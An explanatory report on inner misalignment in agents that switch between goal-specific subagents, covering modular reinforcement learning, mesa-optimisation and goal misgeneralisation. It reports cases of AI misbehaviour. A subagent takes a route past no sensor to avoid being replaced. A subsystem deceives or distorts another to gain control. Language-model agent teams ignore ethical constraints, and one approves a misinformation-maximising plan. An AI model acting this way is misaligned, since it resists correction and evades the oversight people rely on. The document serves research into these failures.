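# Inner misalignment in agents that switch between goal-specific subagents

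## What is an agent that switches between goal-specific subagents?

An agent that switches between goal-specific subagents is a decision-making system made up of several subagents, each with its own goal, and a switch that decides which of them acts. A warehouse robot might have one subagent for delivering parcels, another for keeping the battery charged, and a switch that decides which one controls the wheels. Engineers have built agents of roughly this kind for more than twenty years, mostly in modular reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using numerical rewards instead of instructions, and the modular version uses a separate learner for each goal.

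Such an agent can fail even if its designers rewarded exactly what they meant to reward. A subagent may have learned a goal other than the one its training rewarded, which AI-safety researchers call inner misalignment. The switch may select the wrong subagent. Even if each subagent has learned the intended goal, the subagents may work against each other in ways that depend on how the designer combined them.

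### A robot with parcels and a battery

Suppose the warehouse robot stands in a corridor, with a charging dock two steps to its left and a delivery hatch three steps to its right. At each moment it can step left, step right or wait. The state consists of the robot's position, its battery level and whether it holds a parcel. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. A reward is a number that the learner receives after a step, such as 10 for reaching the hatch with a parcel or 6 for reaching the dock.

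Rewards that come sooner count for more. For each step of delay, a reward's value is multiplied by the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a delivery on the third step, after two steps of delay, is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 now, while the dock, after one step of delay, is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. With γ at 0.5, the same two rewards are worth 2.5 and 3, so the dock is worth more.

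The Q-value of an action is the total future reward, discounted for delay, that a learner expects after taking that action in a given state. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition, which for a state s, an action a and a policy π amounts to

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀ is the reward for the step just taken, r₁ the reward for the step after it, and E the average over everything that chance decides. The policy matters because it supplies all the actions after a. The same step to the left has a different Q-value if something else will be steering afterwards.

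Now give the robot two subagents, one that learns only from the delivery reward and one that learns only from the charging reward. If one counts just the next delivery and the next recharge, their Q-values at γ = 0.9 are these:

| Action | Delivery subagent | Charging subagent | Sum | Sum if all charging rewards were ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6.56 | 5.40 | 11.96 | 60.56 |
| Wait | 7.29 | 4.86 | 12.15 | 55.89 |
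| Right | 8.10 | 4.37 | 12.47 | 51.84 |

Each subagent's column is calculated on the assumption that this subagent alone will control every later action. Laroche and colleagues call this assumption egocentric planning, and it is often false when two subagents share a body.

A designer could instead train one learner on both rewards at once. The main reason to split the task is that each learner then has fewer states to handle. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses the example of a simulated rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. The rabbit's position alone gives 25 states, adding the wolf's position gives 625, and adding the food's gives 15,625. Two separate learners, one for the food and one for the wolf, face 625 states each. Splitting may have other benefits too. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with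 competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared a single network with a modular one on a problem much like the robot's battery, in which an agent must keep several variables in balance. The modular agent, which had one Q-learner per variable, needed less externally imposed exploration, learned from less experience and coped better with disturbances outside its training conditions.

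### Switches, combiners and gates

A switch gives one subagent full control of the next action. Simpkins and Isbell built a switch called Arbi-Q that is itself a reinforcement learner. Its actions are the subagents, and it has its own reward for how well the whole agent does, receiving 1 for a step on which the rabbit finds food, 0 for meeting the wolf, and 0.5 for any other step. It learned to let the wolf-avoiding subagent act when the wolf was close and the food-finding subagent act when the wolf was far away. A similar switch in the warehouse robot might give control to the charging subagent whenever the battery falls below a fifth of its capacity. The robot would then step left, and the delivery subagent's 8.1 would not affect the decision.

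A combiner adds or weighs the preferences of all the subagents without giving any of them control. With the numbers in the table, it adds up each row and sends the robot right, the action with the largest total (12.47). Russell and Zimdars (2003) describe this design in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They call the part that does the adding an "arbitrator", but Simpkins and Isbell use the same word for a switch.

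A learned gate computes a weight for each subagent and uses the weights to blend their outputs. In a small grid experiment, *Gradient Routing* (2024) used a network with two "experts", one for walking to a diamond and one for walking to a ghost. The gate takes a weighted average of the experts' outputs, and a final layer turns it into action probabilities. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Wolf and Musolesi, 2023) averages the action probabilities themselves. Suppose the robot's charging subagent puts probability 0.9 on stepping left, its delivery subagent puts 0.9 on stepping right, and each puts 0.05 on each of the other steps. If the gate gives charging a weight of 0.7 and delivery 0.3, the robot steps left with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645 and right with probability 0.305. It therefore walks away from the dock roughly three times in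 ten, even though charging has the larger weight. The gate acts as a switch only when the weights are 1 and 0.

Designers have a practical reason to blend subagents instead of choosing one. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter a little in the direction that reduces error, and an all-or-nothing choice can't be changed a little. Wolf and Musolesi built both versions. In the all-or-nothing version, they drew a single subagent at random according to the selector's probabilities and used a smooth approximation of that draw to compute the updates. Across four simulated environments, the blending version needed less experience to learn, while the all-or-nothing choice made training noisier.

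Gradient descent also ties the gate and the subagents together. *Router Drift Control* (2026) derives the updates for large mixture-of-experts networks, which read their input in small pieces called tokens and consult a few experts for each. If gⱼ is the weight on expert j, zⱼ the score behind that weight, and aⱼ a measure of how far that expert's output pushes the error L up, then, with the set of consulted experts held fixed,

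∂L/∂zⱼ = gⱼ (aⱼ − Σₑ gₑaₑ)

where the sum runs over the consulted experts. Training therefore raises the score of an expert whose output is better than the current blend. The consulted experts learn in proportion to their weights, and an expert outside the set learns nothing from that token at that layer. An expert of this sort is a slice of one layer, and nothing in the arrangement gives it a goal. "Mixture of experts" is a statement about wiring, and a network can fit the description without containing a single subagent.

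These differences determine which agents a published result applies to. Russell and Zimdars showed that summing the subagents' Q-values leads to globally optimal behaviour if every subagent learns by Sarsa, which updates Q-values from the actions the whole agent actually takes. With ordinary Q-learning, each subagent assumes its own best action will come next, and the sum gives suboptimal behaviour. Neither finding applies to a switch that never reads the Q-values, and in the rabbit's world Arbi-Q did equally well with both methods.

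The same caution applies to attractors, which Laroche and colleagues derive from summing Q-values. These are states where the summed values favour staying put over progress towards any goal. A switching agent carries out one subagent's preferred action, so it cannot stall in this way, though it can still get the robot nowhere by sending it left and right repeatedly. Reward scale is also a problem for agents that sum. Multiplying every charging reward by ten doesn't change what the charging subagent would do by itself, but it moves the combiner's choice from right to left in the last column of the table. Simpkins and Isbell tested this kind of change by making the wolf-avoider's rewards ten times larger. The summing agent settled at a lower score, while the switching agent showed no loss.

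Simpkins and Isbell summarise a proof, derived from Arrow's theorem on voting, that no rule for turning subagents' preferences into one action, including summing, can meet a short list of reasonable conditions once there are three or more actions. Their own switch avoids this result by dropping the condition that no subagent may always get its choice, since the switch, if counted as a subagent, always does. The evidence from *Gradient Routing* is narrower because it comes from a gate, and extending it to sums would take a separate experiment.

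A combiner also gives every action a single total, so it can rank any two actions, but a switch need not produce such a ranking. That leaves open whether the subagents together have one goal. *Why Subagents?* addresses this question using incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good.

### Subagents by design and subagents by accident

In all of these agents, a designer chose the goals and built a subagent for each. The designer of the warehouse robot can identify the charging subagent, read its reward function and disconnect it. But a single network trained on a single reward might also develop subagents that nobody designed. *selection processes for subagents*, a post presented as "rough thoughts", looks for training processes that might favour such an architecture. In this case, the subagent is a hypothesis about what the network's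 learned parameters are doing, and researchers have to find it before they can disconnect it. Experiments on deliberately built subagents can show how the structure behaves once it exists, but not how often ordinary training creates it.

Software developers have recently begun using "subagent" in another sense. In *Building an internal agent*, a subagent is an agent that another agent starts. This describes a relationship between programs and doesn't imply that the subagent has a standing goal or that a switch gives it control.

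### The vocabulary of inner alignment

Most of the terms for a mismatch between what training rewards and what a trained system pursues come from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. During training, the base optimiser, usually some form of gradient descent, searches for network parameters that score well on the base objective, the reward or loss by which training selects the system. The resulting network may be a bundle of habits, or it may itself search, comparing possible plans by a criterion that it represents internally. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind of network a mesa-optimiser (from *mesa*, which they offer as the Greek opposite of *meta*) and its criterion the mesa-objective.

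Good results alone do not make something an optimiser in this sense. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but the searching was all done by the person who designed it. If the network is a mesa-optimiser, two searches sit one inside the other. Where θ stands for the parameters and π_θ for the policy they produce, an idealised version reads:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

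π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

The first line scores only the policy. O_mesa affects the score only through the behaviour it leads to, so training can produce any mesa-objective that leads to good behaviour in the training environments. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective, while outer alignment concerns the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended. If designers reward a robot for each parcel that leaves the shelf when they meant to reward it for each parcel that reaches a customer, the robot has an outer alignment problem even if it learns its reward perfectly.

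Hubinger and colleagues call a system pseudo-aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not reliably elsewhere. They give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, the agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to reach a door or to reach something red. The two goals lead to different behavior in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

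"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes several kinds of pseudo-alignment. In proxy alignment, the system pursues something that was correlated with the base objective in training. For example, a robot whose goal is to maximise the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor will clean well until it gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. In approximate alignment, the network cannot represent the base objective exactly, so it pursues an approximation. In suboptimality alignment, an error or limitation leads a system with a different goal to behave well. A robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence may clean well while it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, but it will stop once it learns otherwise, even though the same correction would help a well-aligned robot.

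Hubinger and colleagues state that "mesa-optimiser" does not mean "subagent". They use the term for a whole network that carries out a search, not for a smaller agent that has emerged within it. A subagent could be a mesa-optimiser, but a subagent that only looks up Q-values in a table is not one. Their paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argues from theory and invented cases, and its conclusion describes the work as "still only speculative".

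Later writers have used "inner misalignment" more loosely. *What is inner alignment?* defines it for systems that learn how to learn new tasks, as a mismatch at test time between the reward function the system has implicitly learned and the desired one. The broad sense is the useful one for agents with subagents. In this sense, a trained system, or a trained part of one, is inner misaligned if it pursues a goal that differs from the base objective of its training, whether or not it uses search to do so.

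Goal misgeneralisation is a related failure, defined by behaviour. In new conditions, a system remains competent but pursues an unintended goal, even though its training feedback was correct. In a capability failure, the system stops acting competently. Suppose the hatch in the training warehouse always had a green lamp above it. If the robot moves to a new building and carries its parcels smoothly to a green exit sign, its goal has misgeneralised, whereas if it spins on an unfamiliar floor, its capabilities have failed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both failures in a simulated agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. The agent got stuck when its view was flipped upside down. When its guide took the wrong order, it followed the guide skilfully and kept collecting penalties.

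*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) turns the distinction into a test. The test is whether the system's path through the new environment is better explained by some reward function that the system is pursuing or by an unoptimised device that just produces such paths. If the reward explanation is more probable and the actual reward is low, the goal has misgeneralised. Shah and colleagues extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and assume nothing about the system's internals. They also require that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting, and count this as satisfied if a little further tuning would get it there. They call that account of capability provisional.

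The difference between capability failures and goal failures affects which repairs work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using learned models of reward and of its actions' consequences. A better model of consequences should reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is biased, the same improvement makes the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. The two kinds of failure are not always separate. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that generate targets and estimate whether they can reach them. It argues that false estimates contribute to both kinds of failure, because judging a target depends on the agent's abilities and also determines which targets it favours.

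A switch can make an agent's behaviour even more misleading. A robot that shuttles between dock and hatch without reaching either looks incompetent, although both subagents may be excellent. A robot that keeps returning to the dock with a full battery seems to show goal misgeneralisation, but each subagent may have the goal its designer intended, and the fault may be entirely in the switch.

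## Where can inner misalignment enter such an agent?

Inner misalignment can enter such an agent in four ways. A subagent can learn a proxy for its goal, the switch can learn a wrong rule for when each goal applies, subagents with the right goals can conflict, and a subagent can act in ways that help it gain or keep control of the switch. This division is the report's own, not an established taxonomy. It combines arguments that researchers made separately, mostly about other kinds of system, and one failure can fit two categories.

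### A subagent learns a proxy

The robot's charging subagent can learn a proxy, just as the maze agent with the red doors did. If the training dock was also the only spot with a rubber floor, the subagent's goal might become standing on rubber. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls this problem unidentifiability, because the training environment contains too little information to single out one goal. Most of the goals that fit the training environment are then wrong.

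Even an informative environment may not help, because training scores only behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. Nothing else can light the lamp, and the reward depends on the light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the light rather than the button press. But a network that aims to press the button and one that aims to light the lamp both press as often as they can, so training gives neither an advantage.

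Splitting a task among subagents probably makes it harder for training to distinguish the intended goal from others. If the charging subagent learns only while it has control, and the switch gives it control only when the battery is low, it experiences only a small part of what happens in the warehouse, so more goals would produce the same behavior during training.

Proxies also take less computation to pursue. A child whose only goal was to spread its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child that dislikes pain can skip the calculation. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that gradient descent would tend to produce a network that pursues a proxy first, and might correct its goal later. To pursue a proxy, the network needs a model of how its actions affect the proxy. To use the proxy to serve the base objective,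 it also needs a model of how the two are related. The post *selection processes for subagents* applies the evolutionary analogy to subagents, suggesting that if the brain contains several agents, each may be optimising something that began as a proxy for genetic fitness.

These arguments are theoretical. The observed cases, such as an agent in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that kept collecting keys it could no longer use, involve whole agents, not subagents that a larger agent switches between.

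### The switch learns a wrong rule

A learned switch also has an identification problem, because different rules can fit its training data equally well. Suppose that during training the battery was low on the night shift and at no other time. The rules "charge when the battery is low" and "charge when it is dark" would then select the same subagent every time. In a dim building, however, the second rule would keep a fully charged robot at the dock all day.

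An invented example shows how this affects the agent's behaviour. On each run the robot has one intended goal, either delivery or charging. The switch selects a subagent once, at the start, and achieving one goal never achieves the other. Let p be the probability that the switch picks the right subagent and c the probability that the chosen subagent reaches its own goal. The robot then reaches the intended goal with probability pc, competently reaches the wrong goal with probability (1 − p)c, and reaches neither with probability 1 − c.

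| Conditions | Switch correct (p) | Subagent reaches own goal (c) | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 99% | 95% | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| New conditions, switch fails | 60% | 95% | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| New conditions, subagents fail | 99% | 60% | 59% | 1% | 40% |

The two faults are hard to tell apart by their success rates in new conditions, which are 57% and 59%. With the faulty switch, the robot completes an errand nobody wanted in 38% of runs, which is goal misgeneralisation even though neither subagent has a wrong goal. With incompetent subagents, it completes no errand in 40% of runs, which is a capability failure.

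The two faults need different repairs. Perfecting the subagents raises the rate of the intended outcome from 59% to 99% if the switch is sound. If the switch is faulty, it raises that rate only from 57% to 60%, and also raises the rate of the wrong outcome from 38% to 40%. An experimenter who can override the switch can find out which fault the robot has by giving control to the right subagent on every run. The robot will then succeed 95% of the time if the switch was at fault and 60% of the time if the subagents were.

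The example depends on the switch choosing once per run. If it chose again at every step, and its errors were independent, the chance of three correct choices in a row would be 0.6³, or about 22%, and the robot would wander and look incompetent. A wrong rule such as "charge when it is dark" produces consistent errors, so the robot still heads purposefully for the dock.

Language models sometimes have to switch between goals themselves. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a test that instructed a model to minimise emissions first, then revert to maximising profit once it had passed a threshold. Newer models consistently recognised the change, but most models tested still drifted from whichever goal was active.

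### Sound subagents conflict

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses the example of a farmer who eats the whole grain store during a famine to show how goals within a single entity can be misaligned over time. Eating now and sowing next season are both legitimate goals, but the farmer meets the first in a way that ruins the second. The warehouse robot can fail in the same way. Its delivery subagent may reach the hatch every time but leave the robot there with too little charge to return to the dock, so the charging subagent takes over when it can no longer succeed. Neither subagent has a mistaken goal, and the switch may have followed its rule exactly. If the agent instead sums its subagents' Q-values, a conflict between them can leave the robot standing still at an attractor.

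The general argument about parts and wholes comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the theoretical problems that arise when an agent is a physical part of the world it acts on. Its example is an agent that builds houses and delegates the stairs to a subagent. A subagent that cares only about stairs is dangerous because it has no reason to leave room for bedrooms. The subagent should therefore care about stairs only in the context of houses, so that its goal "points back" to the larger one.

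To achieve this, the agent could give the stair-builder the full house-building goal and everything needed to apply it, but that would put a second house-builder inside the first, and splitting the task would not have made it smaller. The subagent has to be simpler than the whole agent, so it has to work with less than the whole goal. The agent then needs a way to ask it to do X that does not amount to asking it to convince the rest of the system that it has done X.

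Demski and Garrabrant think avoiding inner misalignment might not be very hard for subagents that people design completely, or for subgoals that an AI sets up explicitly. They are more worried about search, which the agent has to use when nobody knows how to divide a problem further. It then looks through a large space of possible solutions, some of which may be mesa-optimisers. For example, a search for a way to make pizza might find an optimiser whose goal is to knead dough.

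They also consider whether one could easily avoid the problem by searching over designs for stairs without building anything that cares about stairs. They reply that a powerful enough search may find optimisers anyway, and that these would have an incentive to become agents. This reply concerns hypothetical systems much stronger than a pair of Q-learners on a grid.

### What the stair-builder argument assumes

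Demski and Garrabrant first published the argument in a blog post, *Subsystem Alignment* (2018). In the comments, Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, objected that it seems to assume subagents compete because they try to optimise long-term goals. A subagent could instead pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only "normal" strategies. Shah gives the example of writing a post. While he writes, he tries to make the post good and rarely thinks about his wider goals, but he doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence as far as possible, as someone with a long-term preference for the best possible post would.

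Nobody in the thread answers him directly, and the closest thing to a reply is in a neighbouring exchange. There, a commenter called nostalgebraist pointed out that engineers handle many mismatches of this kind by limiting what a subsystem can output. If it can only choose which items to show a user, not much could go wrong even if it were superhumanly intelligent. David Manheim answered that the discussion assumes the agent cannot pass its full objective to the subsystem, so the subsystem's goal will be incompletely defined however intelligent it is.

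Manheim's point also limits what Shah's restrictions can do. A stair-building subagent with one afternoon and a fixed supply of timber is unlikely to fight the rest of the agent for control of the building site, but it can still put the staircase where the kitchen should go. Shah's objection therefore works well against the worry that subagents will become rivals, but much less well against the simpler worry that a subagent will ignore whatever its instructions leave out.

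Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, give a reason to think that subagents might not ignore so much outside their own goals. Someone fetching cocoa powder to bake a cake will avoid ruining the other ingredients on the way, because the subgoal carries implicit constraints against making the other subgoals much harder. But the person can infer those constraints from knowing about the cake. A subagent trained from the start on a reward for cocoa has no such knowledge to draw on, so a designer would have to put the constraints into its reward or its permitted actions.

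### A subagent influences the switch

A subagent can affect which subagent acts next without having any access to the switch's code, because the switch reads the state of the world and the subagent's actions change that state. Suppose the robot has two routes to the hatch. The short one takes three steps but passes a sensor that reports the battery level, and half the time the report makes the switch hand control to the charging subagent. The long route takes five steps and has no sensor. Counting only the next delivery, worth 10, and treating an interrupted one as worthless, the value of each route at γ = 0.9 depends on how the delivery subagent learns:

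| Route | If it expects to keep control | If it learns from what the whole agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Short, past the sensor | 8.10 | 4.05 |
| Long, no sensor | 6.56 | 6.56 |

Under egocentric planning, the subagent gives interruptions no weight and takes the short route. If it learns by Sarsa, it takes the long route and keeps control until the battery is flat. Sarsa suits a summing agent, but under a switch it can teach a subagent to avoid being replaced. The subagent in this invented case has no model of the switch, and its goal is not wrong. It has learned by trial and error that the long route leads to more deliveries.

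Lock-in can also happen without any goals. Under the mixture-of-experts updates in *Router Drift Control*, an expert with an early lead gets more training and may keep its lead for that reason alone.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a more deliberate version, in an agent with an epistemic subsystem, which aims at accurate beliefs, and an instrumental subsystem, which uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the instrumental subsystem becomes much more capable than the epistemic one, it may find it easier to fool the epistemic subsystem than to do well. They conclude that a design should have "robustness to relative scale", meaning that its safety should not depend on its parts being about equally powerful. A mild form of the problem already occurs in generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other, because training can fail when one network gets too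 strong. Shah, in the same comment thread, thought the bigger flaw in the sketch was that the epistemic subsystem cannot observe the agent's actions, since observing them would be the easiest way to catch the deception.

Garrabrant described the opposite case in those comments. An epistemic subsystem whose goal is an accurate map of the world might slightly distort the map so that the parts relying on it give the subsystem more control, then use that control to make the world more predictable. He called the scenario "pretty unrealistic" and thought a system was much more likely to go wrong in some random direction.

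One argument in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* is that pressure of this kind would grow with competence. Someone who doesn't care about money on Tuesdays, and so ignores free money every Tuesday, will regret it on Wednesday and try to change. Similarly, an agent whose goals apply only in some contexts has a reason, while one goal is active, to interfere with the contexts where that goal is inactive. The analogy applies only to an agent that can notice its own switching and do something about it. Q-learners under a fixed switch can at most happen upon a corridor that has no sensor.

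### From aligned parts to an aligned whole, and back

"Every part is aligned" can mean that each part pursues the goal its designer assigned to it. The whole can still be misaligned in that case. The robot with the faulty switch has two sound subagents but reaches the wrong goal on 38% of runs. Counting the switch as a part and requiring its rule to be right would rule out this failure, but not the flat battery at the hatch. The phrase can also mean that each part pursues the objective of the whole, which the stair-builder is too small to do. Even parts that all pursued that objective could fail to coordinate, as when two removal men each leave the last box for the other.

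The most detailed experiments concern teams of language models, which have no switch. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single model with a team of copies in different roles on the same business tasks. Ten tasks called for a consultancy proposal and two for software, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. "Aligned" meant following the published behaviour guidelines on which the developer, Anthropic, had trained the model. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on the guidelines. Some of the difference arose because single models refused more of the consultancy tasks, but about 78% of the gap on those tasks remained when the researchers excluded refusals. People who rated a sample of the proposals without knowing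 their origin also judged the teams' work less ethical, giving it 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single models' work.

The transcripts show something close to the stair-builder's mistake. A manager agent divided the task, and the agents working on the pieces tended to drop any constraint that their instructions didn't spell out. When agents with broad roles emailed ethical concerns, the agents preparing financial projections ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, although its own algorithm was more balanced. These agents had narrow, short-lived assignments, much as Shah proposed, and showed no sign of competing for control, but they still neglected the larger goal. All of them had received the same training in the guidelines, so knowing the constraint was not enough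 to make them apply it to a narrow job.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics penalty on the same scale fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.142 in the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default". The results support that conclusion, including the qualifier "by default", since the penalty varied by model and task.

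Other work on groups of language models supports the same conclusion. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), pressure to agree pushed populations of individually aligned agents into lasting misaligned states. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which agents spoke could change the outcome dramatically, even though all were told to follow identical standards. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts the general conclusion but notes that the studies it reviews use different notions of alignment, and that none establishes that its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Experiments of this kind therefore show that well-aligned parts often make a less aligned whole, but the claim that perfectly aligned parts can do so rests on constructed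 cases like the robot's.

An aligned whole doesn't imply aligned parts either. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system of unreliable language-model agents in which the agents that verify and evaluate the work have access to different information. On an impossible literature task, the system moved over five rounds from attempting fabrication towards refusing and proposing alternatives, without being instructed to do so. This is a single task, but it illustrates how a system's structure can make up for faulty parts.

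A gate can similarly hide a faulty subagent. Suppose one subagent causes harm half the time it acts and the others never do. If the gate gives it control 2% of the time in testing, the whole agent causes harm 1% of the time and looks nearly safe. If new conditions raise that share to 60%, the agent causes harm 30% of the time, even though no subagent has changed. Good behaviour by the whole agent in testing is therefore weaker evidence about the subagents that were used less often.

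Inspecting every part separately would avoid this problem, if the parts can be found. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and studies how it might decompose into component agents. In this model, suppressing a badly behaved component reduces misalignment strictly more than only reinforcing a well-behaved one. But the proofs do not require a component to correspond to any identifiable circuit in a trained network, so an engineer might know that a decomposition exists and still be unable to find a component to suppress.

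## Does training produce subagents that nobody designed?

Ordinary training can produce a network that pursues one goal in some situations and a different goal in others. Nobody has yet shown that it also produces separate subagents with a switch between them. The arguments for expecting this come mainly from Ryan Kidd's post *selection processes for subagents*. The evidence comes from simulated evolution, small networks that do arithmetic, and simulated agents in mazes and grids.

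Kidd asks which pressures in training could favour an agent made of "agent modules", parts of a network that each act on their own coherent preferences. He excludes subagents that an agent-like system might create on purpose, such as when it delegates a task. He lists five pressures, two of which would produce a switch between modules.

The other three are less direct. A network trained among other agents may need to predict them. To predict how a tribe will share its food, for example, it might be easiest to simulate each member and their preferences. If the network starts using that simulation to choose its own actions, it may act as though a committee governed it. Kidd calls this ecology internalisation. The last step is doubtful, since a chess program can model its opponent's plans without adopting them, and Kidd doesn't settle when simulated agents would enter a network's own decisions.

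Strong selection for performance might also favour internal critics and rivals, because they expose errors. Kidd asks whether an actor-critic arrangement, in which one part acts and another estimates how well things are going, ever arises without being designed. The remaining pressure is a changing environment. An animal that always needs food but only sometimes meets predators may acquire separate systems for eating and hiding, if that is easier than building a new goal into the old system. A mutation that damages the hiding system then leaves the animal able to eat.

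### Two plans before the fact is known

Suppose an animal meets a predator that it should fight if the predator is weak and flee if it is strong, but it cannot yet tell which. If either plan takes a long time to work out and there is little time to act, the animal does best by preparing both and dropping one when it learns the predator's strength. Kidd argues that if preparing each plan takes an agent-like process, which ranks possible actions and perhaps searches among them, the need to prepare both could favour a brain that runs two such processes side by side. The predator's strength, once known, would then determine which process controls the body.

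The same argument applies to a network whose layers run in a fixed order. A network might have ten layers and need six of them to work out either plan. If the predator's strength enters at the first layer, the network can compute just the plan it needs. If it enters at the ninth, both plans must be ready by the eighth. Computing them one after the other would take twelve layers, so the network has to compute them in parallel.

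This works only if most of the computation depends on the missing fact. If fighting and fleeing share most of their steps, one process can run the shared steps and branch at the end. An animal with more time could use a single planner, and an easy problem might not need a planner.

Kidd proposes a test in which a network sees most of the information relevant to a decision and has to store its results in the second-last layer. Only the last layer would receive a random fact that largely determines the right action. If the pressure is strong, the earlier layers should split into modules that each prepare a policy, and the last layer should act as a gate between them. Kidd also expects the network to contain two copies of its planning machinery, unless it can learn one planner and call it from two places.

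A network that does well in this game must have both answers available in the second-to-last layer, because the last layer cannot compute either one, so finding both answers there would prove little. Experimenters would need to examine earlier layers to see whether separate circuits computed the answers, and whether either circuit compared actions by how well they served a goal or just reproduced a memorised response. Kidd himself calls the test somewhat artificial and asks which reinforcement-learning task would create the same pressure.

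### Small circuits under an overseer

Kidd's other explanation for how a switch could arise doesn't involve a hidden fact. If an environment contains many goals that vary independently, a complicated overall goal might be hard to learn as one large circuit. Training might more easily find several small "agent-like" circuits that approximate the overall goal, and an overseer that switches between them.

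The argument is based on volume in parameter space, where each point is one possible setting of all the network's parameters. A small circuit fixes few parameters and leaves the rest free, so many points contain it. If each parameter in a circuit must lie within a fraction ε of its range, a circuit of k parameters fills about εᵏ of the space, ignoring the different places in the network where the same circuit could sit. Four such circuits and a switch of s parameters fill about ε⁴ᵏ⁺ˢ, while one large circuit of K parameters fills about εᴷ. Since ε is below 1, the four small circuits and their switch fill more of the space whenever 4k + s is less than K.

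When goals share a skill, the preference for small circuits that was supposed to split the agent up can instead favour keeping most of it together. Suppose the warehouse robot has four errands, navigation takes 900 parameters, each errand's goal takes 20, and the switch takes 10. Four complete agents need 4 × 920 + 10 = 3,690 correct parameters, while one navigator shared by the four goals needs 900 + 80 + 10 = 990.

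Kidd partly allows for this, since he expects subagents with different goals to share a model of the world when it is too large to duplicate. But if they also share the navigator, each "subagent" in the example has only 20 parameters of its own, which specify a destination, and it can hardly be called an agent. Volume is also only a rough guide to what gradient descent will find, and Kidd only suspects that the two are linked.

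He proposed testing for this pressure by training networks of increasing depth on a goal that one complicated circuit satisfies exactly and several small circuits, combined in a later layer, satisfy nearly as well. Small circuits should become relatively more common as the network grows and as the goal becomes easier to split. A commenter suggested a task in which experimenters could adjust how well the problem splits. The network receives equal numbers of samples from two bell curves and estimates the median of the combined samples. If the curves are far apart, it can find the largest number in the lower group and the smallest in the upper group separately, then average them. As the curves move together, it has to make more comparisons across the groups.

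Nobody appears to have published results from either test. Even a clear result on medians would tell us about modules in general rather than subagents, because a circuit that finds a maximum has no goal.

### Evolving networks under changing goals

In 2005 Kashtan and Alon simulated the evolution of logic circuits and tiny neural networks by repeatedly copying the best-scoring candidates with random changes. The networks received an image four pixels wide and two high, and had to recognise certain patterns in its left and right halves. When the goal was always to detect a pattern in both halves, the evolved networks had no clear modules. In other runs, Kashtan and Alon kept switching between this goal and a second one, detecting a pattern in at least one half. They called such goals modularly varying because each new goal combines the same subproblems differently. In these runs, the networks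 evolved one module for each half of the image and a small final part that combined the two answers, and only the final part had to change when the goal did.

Their measure of modularity compares the connections inside modules with the number that chance would put there. In its basic form, before they normalised it against random networks, it is

Q = Σₛ [ lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)² ]

where L is the number of connections in the network, lₛ the number inside module s, and dₛ the number of connection ends at that module's nodes. For two modules with five internal connections each and one connection between them, Q is 2 × [5/11 − (11/22)²], or about 0.41. Treating the whole network as one module gives 0. Like the label "mixture of experts", the score describes only wiring.

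Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeated changes of goal push a population towards designs where good solutions for each goal lie close together, and that these designs tend to be modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve with algebra. The model also helps to explain why evolution can be much faster under modularly varying goals than under a constant one.

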